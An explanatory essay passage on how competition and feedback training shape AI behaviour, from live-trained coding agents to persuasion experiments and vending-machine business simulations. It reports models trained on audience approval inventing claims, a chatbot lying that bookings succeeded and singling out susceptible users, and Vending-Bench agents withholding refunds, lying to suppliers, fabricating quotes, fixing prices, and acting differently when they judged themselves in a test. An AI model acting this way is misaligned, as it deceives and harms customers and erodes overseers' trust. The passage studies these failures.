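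Krueger and colleagues distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether a learning algorithm responds to it. The incentive to change users exists whenever doing so would raise the score. It stays *hidden* if the algorithm never accounts for how today's recommendation affects next month's users. Changing the algorithm can *reveal* the incentive even if the developer doesn't change how the score is calculated.

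The researchers demonstrated this with a small game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's score but subtracts one point from the next. A program that always defects averages −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained programs to maximize only the current round's score, so the programs should have defected, and with ordinary policy-gradient training they almost always did.

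The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations. In the round when scores are compared, a program that has been cooperating scores 0, while one that has been defecting scores −0.5. The copying rule therefore favours cooperators, although no individual program learned to value the future. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it stands for any behaviour that gives up reward now to improve the conditions for earning reward later.

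In a simulated news service, copying the best recommenders made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience usually ended up as a single type of user. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the articles left. The results are therefore not evidence of how strongly real readers respond, but they do show that selection among models can strengthen such effects. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the additional change in interests appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that less accurate recommenders could not exploit the incentive.

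Composer's training on individual reactions probably leaves this incentive mostly hidden, because the feedback arrives within an hour and a programmer's habits change over weeks. Choosing between checkpoints is more likely to reveal it. Robinson's (2026) talk on Cursor's training, *Recursive Model Improvement*, describes an "outer loop" in which A/B tests show which checkpoint users prefer, and the results inform the tests and tasks for later models. Suppose one checkpoint gradually leads people to stop reviewing its work. They would keep more of its edits, and in a long enough trial it could beat a checkpoint that wrote better code. Cursor has not reported such a case, but it would not detect one by measuring how many edits users keep.

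Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by *context swapping*, which rotates the programs through separate copies of the environment. A program that improves its environment then mostly benefits whichever program comes next. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most versions of the game, but did not work well in the news simulation. The closest equivalent for a company would be to rotate users among checkpoints, but it then couldn't measure which checkpoint keeps its users, since that requires the same people to stay with the same version, as they did in Chai's 30-day trial.

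### What the developer still decides

The phrase "bypassing developer choice" describes part of what happened at Cursor. Nobody there decided that Composer should break its tool calls or ask needless questions. Training produced those behaviours because the reward favoured them, and Cursor's staff intervened only afterwards. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person approves each checkpoint or passing the tests is enough. With releases every few hours, a person approving each one would have little time to look for anything the tests had missed.

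But Cursor's staff chose which reactions to record, how to convert them into a reward, what to test and what to monitor. They could also fix the reward once they saw what it produced. They no longer decided each change in behaviour, but they still controlled the rules that generated the changes. They could exercise that control only over behaviour that somebody measured. Cursor could correct Composer's habit of asking too many questions because it tracked how often Composer made edits. A change in something it did not track could have continued through dozens of releases.

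Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how much staff shape a model's behavior before live training begins. They added rewards for coding style and communication, and a penalty for creating to-do lists and leaving items unfinished. They also watched for unexpected habits, such as writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and occasionally added new rewards in response. In one of their tests, the agent gets questions it should answer without touching the code. This guards against too much editing, the opposite of the fault that live training had produced.

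Cursor also made Composer 2 pay for effort. The reward includes a deduction of

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the agent has used, and *k* and *q* control the shape of the curve. If *k* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, the first three units of effort cost 2 points in total, but going from 96 units to 99 costs only about 0.3. The agent therefore learns to finish easy tasks quickly and to keep working on hard ones. An additional step is worthwhile only if it improves the result by more than the step costs, which makes Composer more like a bounded agent within each task. Cursor itself sets no such limit on its own improvement measures, since no share of kept edits counts as enough.

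Competition affected this process indirectly. Only people who keep using Composer generate feedback, so those who leave for a competitor stop influencing the model. Cursor did not describe using payments as a reward, and it did not select checkpoints by how much money they earned. Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions for particular organizations, which would further narrow the group that shapes each model.

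Other companies have a commercial reason to copy the method. Dzhulgakov thinks every company that builds applications on AI should look to Cursor as an example, and Cassano recommends training to any company with a product to optimize and enough usage. Both have a commercial interest in the idea, Dzhulgakov especially, because Fireworks helps customers train models. Companies can also use usage data to train models that do not learn live. Cursor says Grok 4.5, a general model it developed with SpaceXAI, was trained on data that included trillions of tokens showing how programmers worked with agents. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and on 30 November it renamed the product Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

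Cassano said Cursor was trying to shorten the interval between versions while working out the right training settings, but would later have to lengthen it again as agents took on longer tasks. An agent that works alone for several hours gets a reaction only when its user returns. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because the user judges a finished result. Staff would have more time to examine each version but would have to work out which of perhaps hundreds of steps led to the reward.

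## Simulated markets in which language models compete for buyers, voters and readers

Cursor expects its users to expose cheating because a programmer soon notices when code doesn't work. But people reading an advertisement, a campaign speech or a post about the news often can't check its claims. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences in these three settings, then measured how often the models misled them. The trained models won more often, and in most comparisons they also misled more often. El and Zou use the title to describe giving up good behaviour for competitive success.

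### How the contests worked

El and Zou gave the models descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon, biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and news articles. They used 1,024 items of each kind for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each item, a model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a short campaign speech or a social media post, and the audience picked one.

Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read both messages, commented on them, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

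The competitors were two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. El and Zou trained each model in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, a program keeps whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred and trains the model to write more like it. *Text feedback* adds a second task, predicting the comments of all 20 characters, so that the model can learn which parts of a message worked.

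The written instructions required every model to be truthful. The sales pitch had to stay true to the product description, the speech had to be faithful to the biography, and the post had to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts". These instructions were the same before and after training.

GPT-4o, a larger model, then compared each message with its source and answered yes-or-no questions. For speeches and posts, it checked for numbers that did not appear in the source, which El and Zou count as disinformation. It also checked speeches for populist phrases such as "take back", and posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. For sales pitches, it checked for unfair or deceptive conduct, using a question based on US consumer protection law. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention what the case was made of. After rejection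 fine-tuning, the pitch advertised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it advertised soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned.

### How much deception increased

In their abstract, El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are not comparable with the increases in deception. The gains are percentage points above an even split when the trained model competed with its untrained version, so a 6.3% increase in sales means the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of the time. The increases in deception are relative to starting rates that were mostly very low.

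The abstract's figures for sales and elections also combine results from different training runs. The table below lists each gain beside the deception rate for the same model and training method.

| Setting | Model and training | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
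| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The best-supported increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing invented figures rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. The 14% increase in deceptive marketing is a rise from about 23 pitches to 27. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times. The trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%, in two rounds, so the whole increase comes from the other one. If the pitches are treated as independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large roughly two times in three. It would do so about one time in four for the abstract's election figure and almost never for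 Qwen's posts.

The direction of the changes is more convincing than their size. Both training methods increased misrepresentation, populism, election disinformation and unsafe encouragement in both models. The exception was Llama's posts, which contained fewer invented numbers after training and still won more likes.

Deception also explains little of the commercial success. Even if every additional misleading pitch from Llama after text feedback had turned a certain loss into a win, its win rate would have risen by only 0.3 points, but it rose by 5.9. By the same calculation, additional misleading posts account for at most 3.1 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain. Most of the gain probably came from style or emphasis, so a developer who filtered out the misleading messages might lose very little. Training a seller can also improve skills unrelated to deception. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports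 that a seller trained by reinforcement learning against fixed buyers captured more of the gains from trade and allocated goods more accurately.

These calculations depend on GPT-4o having caught most of the false claims. El and Zou checked 20 of its judgements by hand for each question and found good agreement, except on unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of ten cases. Twenty messages are too few to reveal a false alarm rate of 1%, which would matter when the rates being compared are around 2%. The sales question is also oddly worded. GPT-4o had to judge whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimizes deceptive conduct, and it could answer no even if the pitch itself contained a false claim. The question about numbers has the opposite weakness, because a harmless addition counts the same as a serious fabrication.

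El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The models again won more often after training. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but average election disinformation did not change. In three of the four combinations of model and training method, the posts contained fewer invented numbers. The effect of training on honesty therefore depended partly on the audience.

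They also asked 38 people to choose between pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that persuasiveness learned from a simulated audience carries over to people, at least in a survey where nobody spends money. It does not show that false claims persuaded them.

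### Who did the selecting

The developer imposed the training in this experiment. Each model produced variants by random sampling, a simulated majority ranked them, and El and Zou's program kept the winner. A model whose pitch lost still continued, and no model earned money, went out of business or was copied because it sold more. The experiment therefore measures what a developer gets by training on competitive success, not whether competition would force a developer to train that way.

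The simulated shoppers saw only the two pitches, so they could not catch an invented feature, return the product or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have other sources of information and may penalize fabrications. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) adds such a penalty to a simulated market, where merchants' sales also depend on a star rating that falls when they fabricate. The merchants have to discover this for themselves.

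However, a rating restrains only a seller who needs to keep it. In the simulations of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), one party could easily create new seller identities and flood the market with fraudulent listings. Larger models were not reliably better at avoiding this kind of market failure. Agents set up as "Skeptical Guardians" improved the results but remained fragile under harder conditions.

A developer can also block some kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election data as unsafe. It accepted their sales and social media data, although the same training method rewards whatever wins in those areas too.

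### Training that singles out susceptible users

El and Zou's models wrote one message for everybody, whereas a chatbot can adapt to what each person reveals in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a version of Llama 3 already trained for safety, used other language models to play the users and rate its replies, and retrained it on new ratings over several rounds.

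In one task, the chatbot had to book travel with a tool that failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another task, users described temptations such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds despite its earlier safety training.

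Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second task susceptible. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else proper advice. To see why, suppose susceptible users score encouragement 1 and honest advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. A chatbot that is always honest averages 0.96, and one that always encourages harmful behaviour averages −0.96. One that gives each group the response it scores highly averages 1, but it gains the extra 0.04 over the honest chatbot only by harming the susceptible users.

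In the main version of the experiment, the susceptible users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot also targeted these users without such hints, as long as something in the conversation distinguished them from the others.

This kind of harm is hard to find with general tests. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues then added safety examples to the training data, which improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about the booking to trying to talk users out of making one.

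The study's main weakness is that language models played the users, and some of their behaviour was deliberately unrealistic. Williams and colleagues point to research by Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the people who rated them. Later evidence from Cheng and colleagues' experiments and the ChatGPT update of April 2025 suggests that user ratings reward flattery, but neither establishes that a model in public use had learned to pick out susceptible people.

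### When competition can protect the user

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that competition among AI providers can also work in the user's favour, even if none of the providers wants quite what the user wants. Their central assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the user's:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

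Here *u* is the user's benefit from taking action *a* when the world is in state *y*, and each *U* is one provider's benefit from the same action. The weights *w* are zero or more and add up to one, *c* is a constant, and ε is the largest error allowed. The user does not need to know the weights.

In the simplest version of the result, each provider commits to a model, and the user works out which one would serve her best and uses only that one. Collina and colleagues look at *Nash equilibria*, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own model. In every such equilibrium, the user gets at most 2ε less than a perfectly aligned model would give her.

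Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose the right drug is worth 10 points to a patient and the wrong one 4, and that half the patients need drug A and half need drug B. Each company cares about patients, but it also gains 8 points when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 8 when she prescribes its rival's. These gains and losses cancel, so the average of the companies' interests equals the patients' interest.

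If the doctor relies on a model from company A that always recommends drug A, patients average 7 points, company A averages 15 and company B averages −1. Company B can do better by offering a model that always names the right drug. The doctor switches to it, patients get 10 points, and company B also gets 10 because its gains and losses now cancel. Company A would like to return to the old arrangement, but the doctor has no reason to accept a model that serves her patients worse.

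The general proof uses the same reasoning. If the user were getting poor advice, any provider could win her over by offering the best possible advice. If no provider wants to do this, each must already be at least as well off as it would be if she got that advice. The user's interest is a weighted average of the providers' interests, so she must be about as well off as she would be with the best advice. Collina and colleagues also prove versions for a user who consults every model and for one who sometimes makes mistakes, with further conditions on what the models can tell her.

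A test of the central assumption used 100 versions of a prompt that asked a language model to judge ethical scenarios, and 100 versions of a prompt for rating films. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single version on ethics, and over 70% less on films. This supports the assumption when models miss the user's wishes in different ways. It is weaker evidence about companies, which may all have the same commercial reason to depart from the user's wishes.

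The most serious problem for the argument is that competitors can share an interest. If both drug companies gained 8 points from any prescription, whoever made the drug, neither would gain by telling the doctor that a patient needed no drug, and no weighted average of their interests would remove the bias. Similarly, if every chatbot company profits from return visits and flattery brings people back, adding companies will not produce an average that favours candour.

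Providers also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and the defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, but their interests add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as if the judge will hear nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer describes every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones as innocent. A defendant described as innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. She wrongly frees a third of all defendants and averages 1.67 points instead of 2.

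The result also requires users who can judge how well each model serves them. El and Zou's shoppers could not, because they had no way to tell an accurate pitch from an invented one. The two papers are therefore compatible, since competition rewards persuasion instead of honesty only when buyers can't recognize honesty. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their users reason unrealistically well and all want the same thing. The second simplification leaves out Williams and colleagues' susceptible minority, who might choose the model that harms them.

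*Toolflation* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI seller agents wrote listings for software tools and AI buyer agents used the listings to choose between the tools. The pressure to compete came from a written instruction to get selected more often, much as an operator might tell an agent to maximize the profit of a simulated vending business. All five commercial models tested as sellers claimed that their tools returned more and more kinds of data, including some that the tools returned less than half the time.

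The most capable tool lost market share in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. With four of the five seller models, buyers still mostly chose capable tools and completed their tasks as well as before. With the fifth, sellers copied each other's claims until the listings no longer distinguished good tools from bad ones. The number of claims that contradicted the sellers' own evidence also differed about tenfold between models. Since all the sellers had the same goal, that difference probably reflects how developers had trained their models. *Toolflation* recommends that developers test models as sellers before deploying them as such.

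## Agents told to make as much money as they can

An operator can give an agent a commercial goal by adding one sentence to its instructions, so competition can change what a company's agents aim for without retraining. How the agents pursue that goal still depends on what they learned in training, as *Toolflation* suggests with sellers that differed greatly in honesty. Anthropic saw how strong the influence of training can be when it told a Claude model to run a shop at a profit and the model kept giving things away.

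### A shopkeeper that could not refuse a discount

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small refrigerator of snacks in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, helped run it. The instructions told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to "generate profits", and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Almost all the customers worked for Anthropic.

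Claudius lost money. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube, others then asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all customers were staff, Claudius praised the point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

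Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests. This explains the discounts well, because Claudius gave each one at a customer's request, but it does not explain every loss. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that cost $15 online. Selling them would have pleased the customer and earned about $85, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Poor memory and inadequate tools probably caused such mistakes, so the first phase shows a trained habit overriding the profit goal in some decisions and incompetence in others.

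### How people responded to the losses

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the changes that followed. Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which was specially trained to run a shop. They gave Claudius customer records, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. They also told it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, and Anthropic counts this research step among the most effective changes.

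The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart showing that the shop had heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October. The model, the tools and the instructions all changed during the same months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, but this did little good. Seymour set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also doubled the number of store credits and tripled the number of refunds, which give up the whole price of an item rather than part of it, as a discount does. Anthropic concluded that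 the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

Seymour's targets were finite, but they did not make Claudius a bounded agent, because a target of this kind is a minimum and an agent that reaches it gets a higher one. In one message, Seymour congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75, or 208% of the target, which implies a target of about $197. Seymour then turned to a quarterly goal of $15,000 and ended the message with "Build the empire."

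The redesigned shop was still easy to exploit. Seymour and Claudius were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, but Seymour cancelled the plan after a member of staff told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system. According to the Journal article quoted in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), one reporter accused Claudius of breaking an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so Claudius cut every price to zero.

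Over several months, people proposed the changes at every stage and decided which to keep, guided by the shop's profits and its more embarrassing mistakes. If the shop had depended on its own earnings, as some agents that hold their own funds do, its early losses might have forced it to close. Instead, Anthropic paid for a redesign and let Claudius open branches in New York and London.

### A simulated year with an open-ended goal

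Vending-Bench is Andon Labs' simulation of a similar business. In the second version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with daily fees, failed deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat it. The main score is an average over five runs. The agent's goal is much more forceful than Claudius's. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that the agent has to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". The balance is measured after one year, so the goal has a time limit, but it sets no target sum and rules out no methods.

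Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, took literally the instruction to make as much money as it could. It turned $500 into about $8,017, according to Inc., while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about $5,478. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a customer who asked for a refund on an expired chocolate bar. Opus 4.6 agreed, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". According to the fan site Claude World, the model's review of the year listed avoiding refunds as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. Opus 4.6 also got a 40% price cut after telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, although it was buying from competitors too.

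In the Arena version of the test, several agents run machines at the same location and can message each other. Opus 4.6 got its three competitors to agree on prices, and bottled water went up to $3. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. Other tactics involved no deception and would be normal for many human shopkeepers, such as raising its Kit Kat price by 75% when a competing machine ran out.

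Later models had the same kind of goal but behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports no case in which Opus 4.8 lied about refunds or used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, both of which earlier Claude models had done. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. In one run it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% after reaching an agreement, and it threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed level.

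Claude Fable 5, released in June, was worse in this respect. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model invented a cheaper offer from another distributor and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every price agreement. Andon Labs then ran other business simulations, and Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude, so this is only suggestive evidence that Fable 5 colludes more.

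In July, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5 in the Arena against GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements and broke 11 of them, while Sol broke two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs, or about $1.42 per simulated year. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, it ignored complaints that deserved a refund instead of promising refunds and then withholding them, as Opus 4.6 had. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business unprompted and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic also reports that it made up quotes from competing suppliers when negotiating with suppliers.

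### Why an agent makes a price agreement and then breaks it

In the July test, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

A rough calculation shows why keeping to the agreement is attractive. Suppose customers want 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. At the agreed price of $2.15, each seller gets a third of the sales and earns 100 × $0.65 = $65 a day. By charging $2.14, Sol sells all 300 bottles and earns $192, a gain of $127. If the others respond with a price war that leaves each seller only $5 a day, Sol earns $60 a day less than under the agreement and loses the $127 gain in a little more than two days.

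An agent does better to keep a price-fixing agreement if it expects that breaking it would start a long price war, and to break it if it expects no response or is near the end of the year. Customers pay more while the agreement lasts and less when someone cheats. Because either choice can maximize profit, knowing only that an agent has an open-ended profit goal is not enough to predict whether it will keep the agreement.

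The wording of the instructions can affect that choice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, describes simulated markets in which language models set prices for competing sellers. The agents saw past prices and profits but could not send messages. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions to earn the highest long-run profit, one of which included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more.

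Prices rose above the competitive level with both sets of instructions, but they rose further without the remark about undercutting. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war. An operator could therefore raise prices with a phrase that seems harmless, without mentioning competitors or wanting to collude. A regulator who read the instructions would find only a request for long-run profit, which most businesses want.

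Agents can also divide up a market without talking to each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which language models with a memory of past rounds ran profit-seeking firms, and the firms came to specialize in different products. A rule against discussing prices would have covered the cartels in the Arena, but not this division of the market or the high prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

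### Whether the models thought it was a game

Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Andon Labs found that later models also recognised this, and thinks it helped them justify bad behaviour. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed agents to message competitors, and treated price coordination as a permitted strategy.

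Some critics of the test argue that an instruction to do whatever it takes invites this conduct, and that an honest person may still bluff in a board game. That is a fair reason not to treat the results as a forecast of how these models would run a real shop. But the models did not consistently treat the test as a game in which morals don't apply. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". It also refused when the testers tried to make it commit insurance fraud. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors anyway.

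According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from a real business. A model that mistook a real shop for a simulation might cheat real customers. A model's bad tendencies can also stay hidden when it knows it is in a simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that behaves well only because it expects punishment may behave worse when it thinks nobody is checking.

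Anthropic reported no comparable fraud in Project Vend, which involved real customers. However, that shop used older models and a milder instruction, and its customers were Anthropic employees. Any of these could explain the difference in behaviour.

### The same shop with a bounded goal

Suppose the owner of a vending machine would be satisfied with a profit of $3,000 by the end of the year. The owner could give the agent that target, or an open-ended goal with other limits. Only some of these limits have any effect once the profit reaches $3,000.

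| Instruction | What the agent may do after earning $3,000 | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the balance at the end of the year | Keep raising profit by any method | No limit on methods or amount |
| Earn a profit of $3,000 | Stop, carry on as before, or seek more | No limit on methods used to reach the target |
| Maximize profit but spend at most $200 a week | Keep raising profit within the cap | Lies and price agreements cost nothing |
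| Maximize profit and close on 31 December | Keep raising profit until that day | Little reason to treat customers well in the last week |
| Maximize profit without lying, withholding refunds or agreeing prices | Keep raising profit by other methods | The agent may find another name for what it is doing |

Only the profit target removes a reason to earn more, but it doesn't specify what the agent should do after reaching it. An agent that has learned to treat every target as a minimum will probably keep trying to earn more, as Claudius did under Seymour. A clearer instruction would be that, after reaching $3,000, the agent should keep the machine stocked at current prices, pay any refunds it owes, and ask the owner before starting anything new.

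The target changes how the agent should treat a refund. A $3.50 refund lowers the balance, so an agent told to make as much money as it can has a reason to refuse unless a satisfied customer will bring back at least that much. An agent with a target of $3,000 and a profit of $3,050 can pay the refund and still meet the target. But if its profit is only $3,001 on the last day, the refund would put it below the target, and it has as much reason to refuse as the maximizing agent.

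Targets can also encourage gambling. Suppose the shop is $300 short of its target in the final week. One order is certain to earn $200. Another has a 40% chance of earning $400 and otherwise loses $300, for an average loss of $20. An agent that maximizes expected profit chooses the safe order. An agent that aims only to reach the target chooses the gamble, because the safe order would leave the shop $100 short. A $200 spending cap would rule out the gamble, because an order that can lose $300 must cost at least that much.

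If the agent is still trying to make as much money as it can, the spending cap makes each dollar more valuable to it and doesn't restrict methods that cost nothing, including dishonest ones. At $1.50 a bottle, $200 buys 133 bottles. If the agent lies to the supplier and gets the 40% discount that Opus 4.6 obtained, the same money buys 222.

An agent with a target may also keep earning after reaching it, as insurance. If its goal is to be as certain as possible of having at least $3,000 at the end of the year, every additional dollar protects against theft or a late refund. The owner can prevent this by counting the target as met when the profit first reaches $3,000, whatever happens later. A bounded goal for a real shop therefore needs an amount, a rule for when it counts as reached, instructions for what to do next, a spending limit, and a list of forbidden methods that still applies when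 the agent is behind.

### Why operators might still prefer the open-ended goal

Telling an agent to make as much money as it can takes one sentence, and the operator does not need to know how much the business can earn. If an operator had taken Gemini 3 Pro's final balance of $5,478 as a sensible target for Vending-Bench and told Opus 4.6 to stop there, the operator would have given up about $2,500 and never learned that more was possible.

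Competition gives operators another reason to tell agents to make as much money as they can. If a shop stops looking for better suppliers at $3,000, neighbours that keep looking may undercut it. Operators who learn a successful competitor's instructions can copy them quickly, and a company could automate the copying, as the program in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market did. Operators also don't bear the full cost of these instructions. When a refund goes unpaid, for example, the operator keeps the money and the customer loses it.

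An operator who tells an agent to make as much money as it can still has good reasons to limit its methods and spending. The law holds people and companies responsible for cartels and fraud, so an agent that fixes prices exposes its operator to penalties and lawsuits. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid a supplier more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership". A rule requiring it to ask a person before making large payments could have prevented this. Claudius had such a restriction, since Anthropic never gave it a way to make purchases without checking with a human.

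The results so far also do not suggest that honest agents must lose. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April, and Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying it used clean tactics. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but Andon Labs later reported that GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude in the Arena runs with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 started all the cartels in those runs and finished last. A handful of simulated runs cannot establish how often honesty is profitable, and it may be less profitable in a market where customers cannot check quality.

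So competition probably pushes operators harder to leave profit unlimited than to allow every method of making it. Many human companies accept any amount of profit but forbid fraud, and the agents of such a company could still be maximizing agents. The harm they do would then depend on how well the operator's list of forbidden methods covers the ways of making money that an agent can discover.

### How much the developer's training can prevent

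An agent follows an instruction only as far as it is able and willing to. Sonnet 3.7 could not run a profitable shop and was too willing to please its customers. Opus 4.6 was much more capable and did things that no operator had specifically requested. Anthropic had foreseen one way to get from the first kind of agent to the second when it suggested, in its first report on Project Vend, that reinforcement learning might one day reward sound business decisions and discourage selling metal cubes at a loss.

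By the time of Opus 4.7, Anthropic was using a training component that covered business skills and resistance to adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this component had contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out when training Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' results fit that explanation. Opus 4.8 no longer lied to suppliers, but it accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 accepted, sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and earned much less.

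The missing component may not account for the whole decline. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its record of earlier events more than twice as often and probably lost more information. It did better at a lower setting but still worse than Opus 4.7. Even so, the episode is a good example of a developer giving up some commercial skill to get a more honest model. That choice affects every business that uses Opus 4.8, which no operator's instruction could do.

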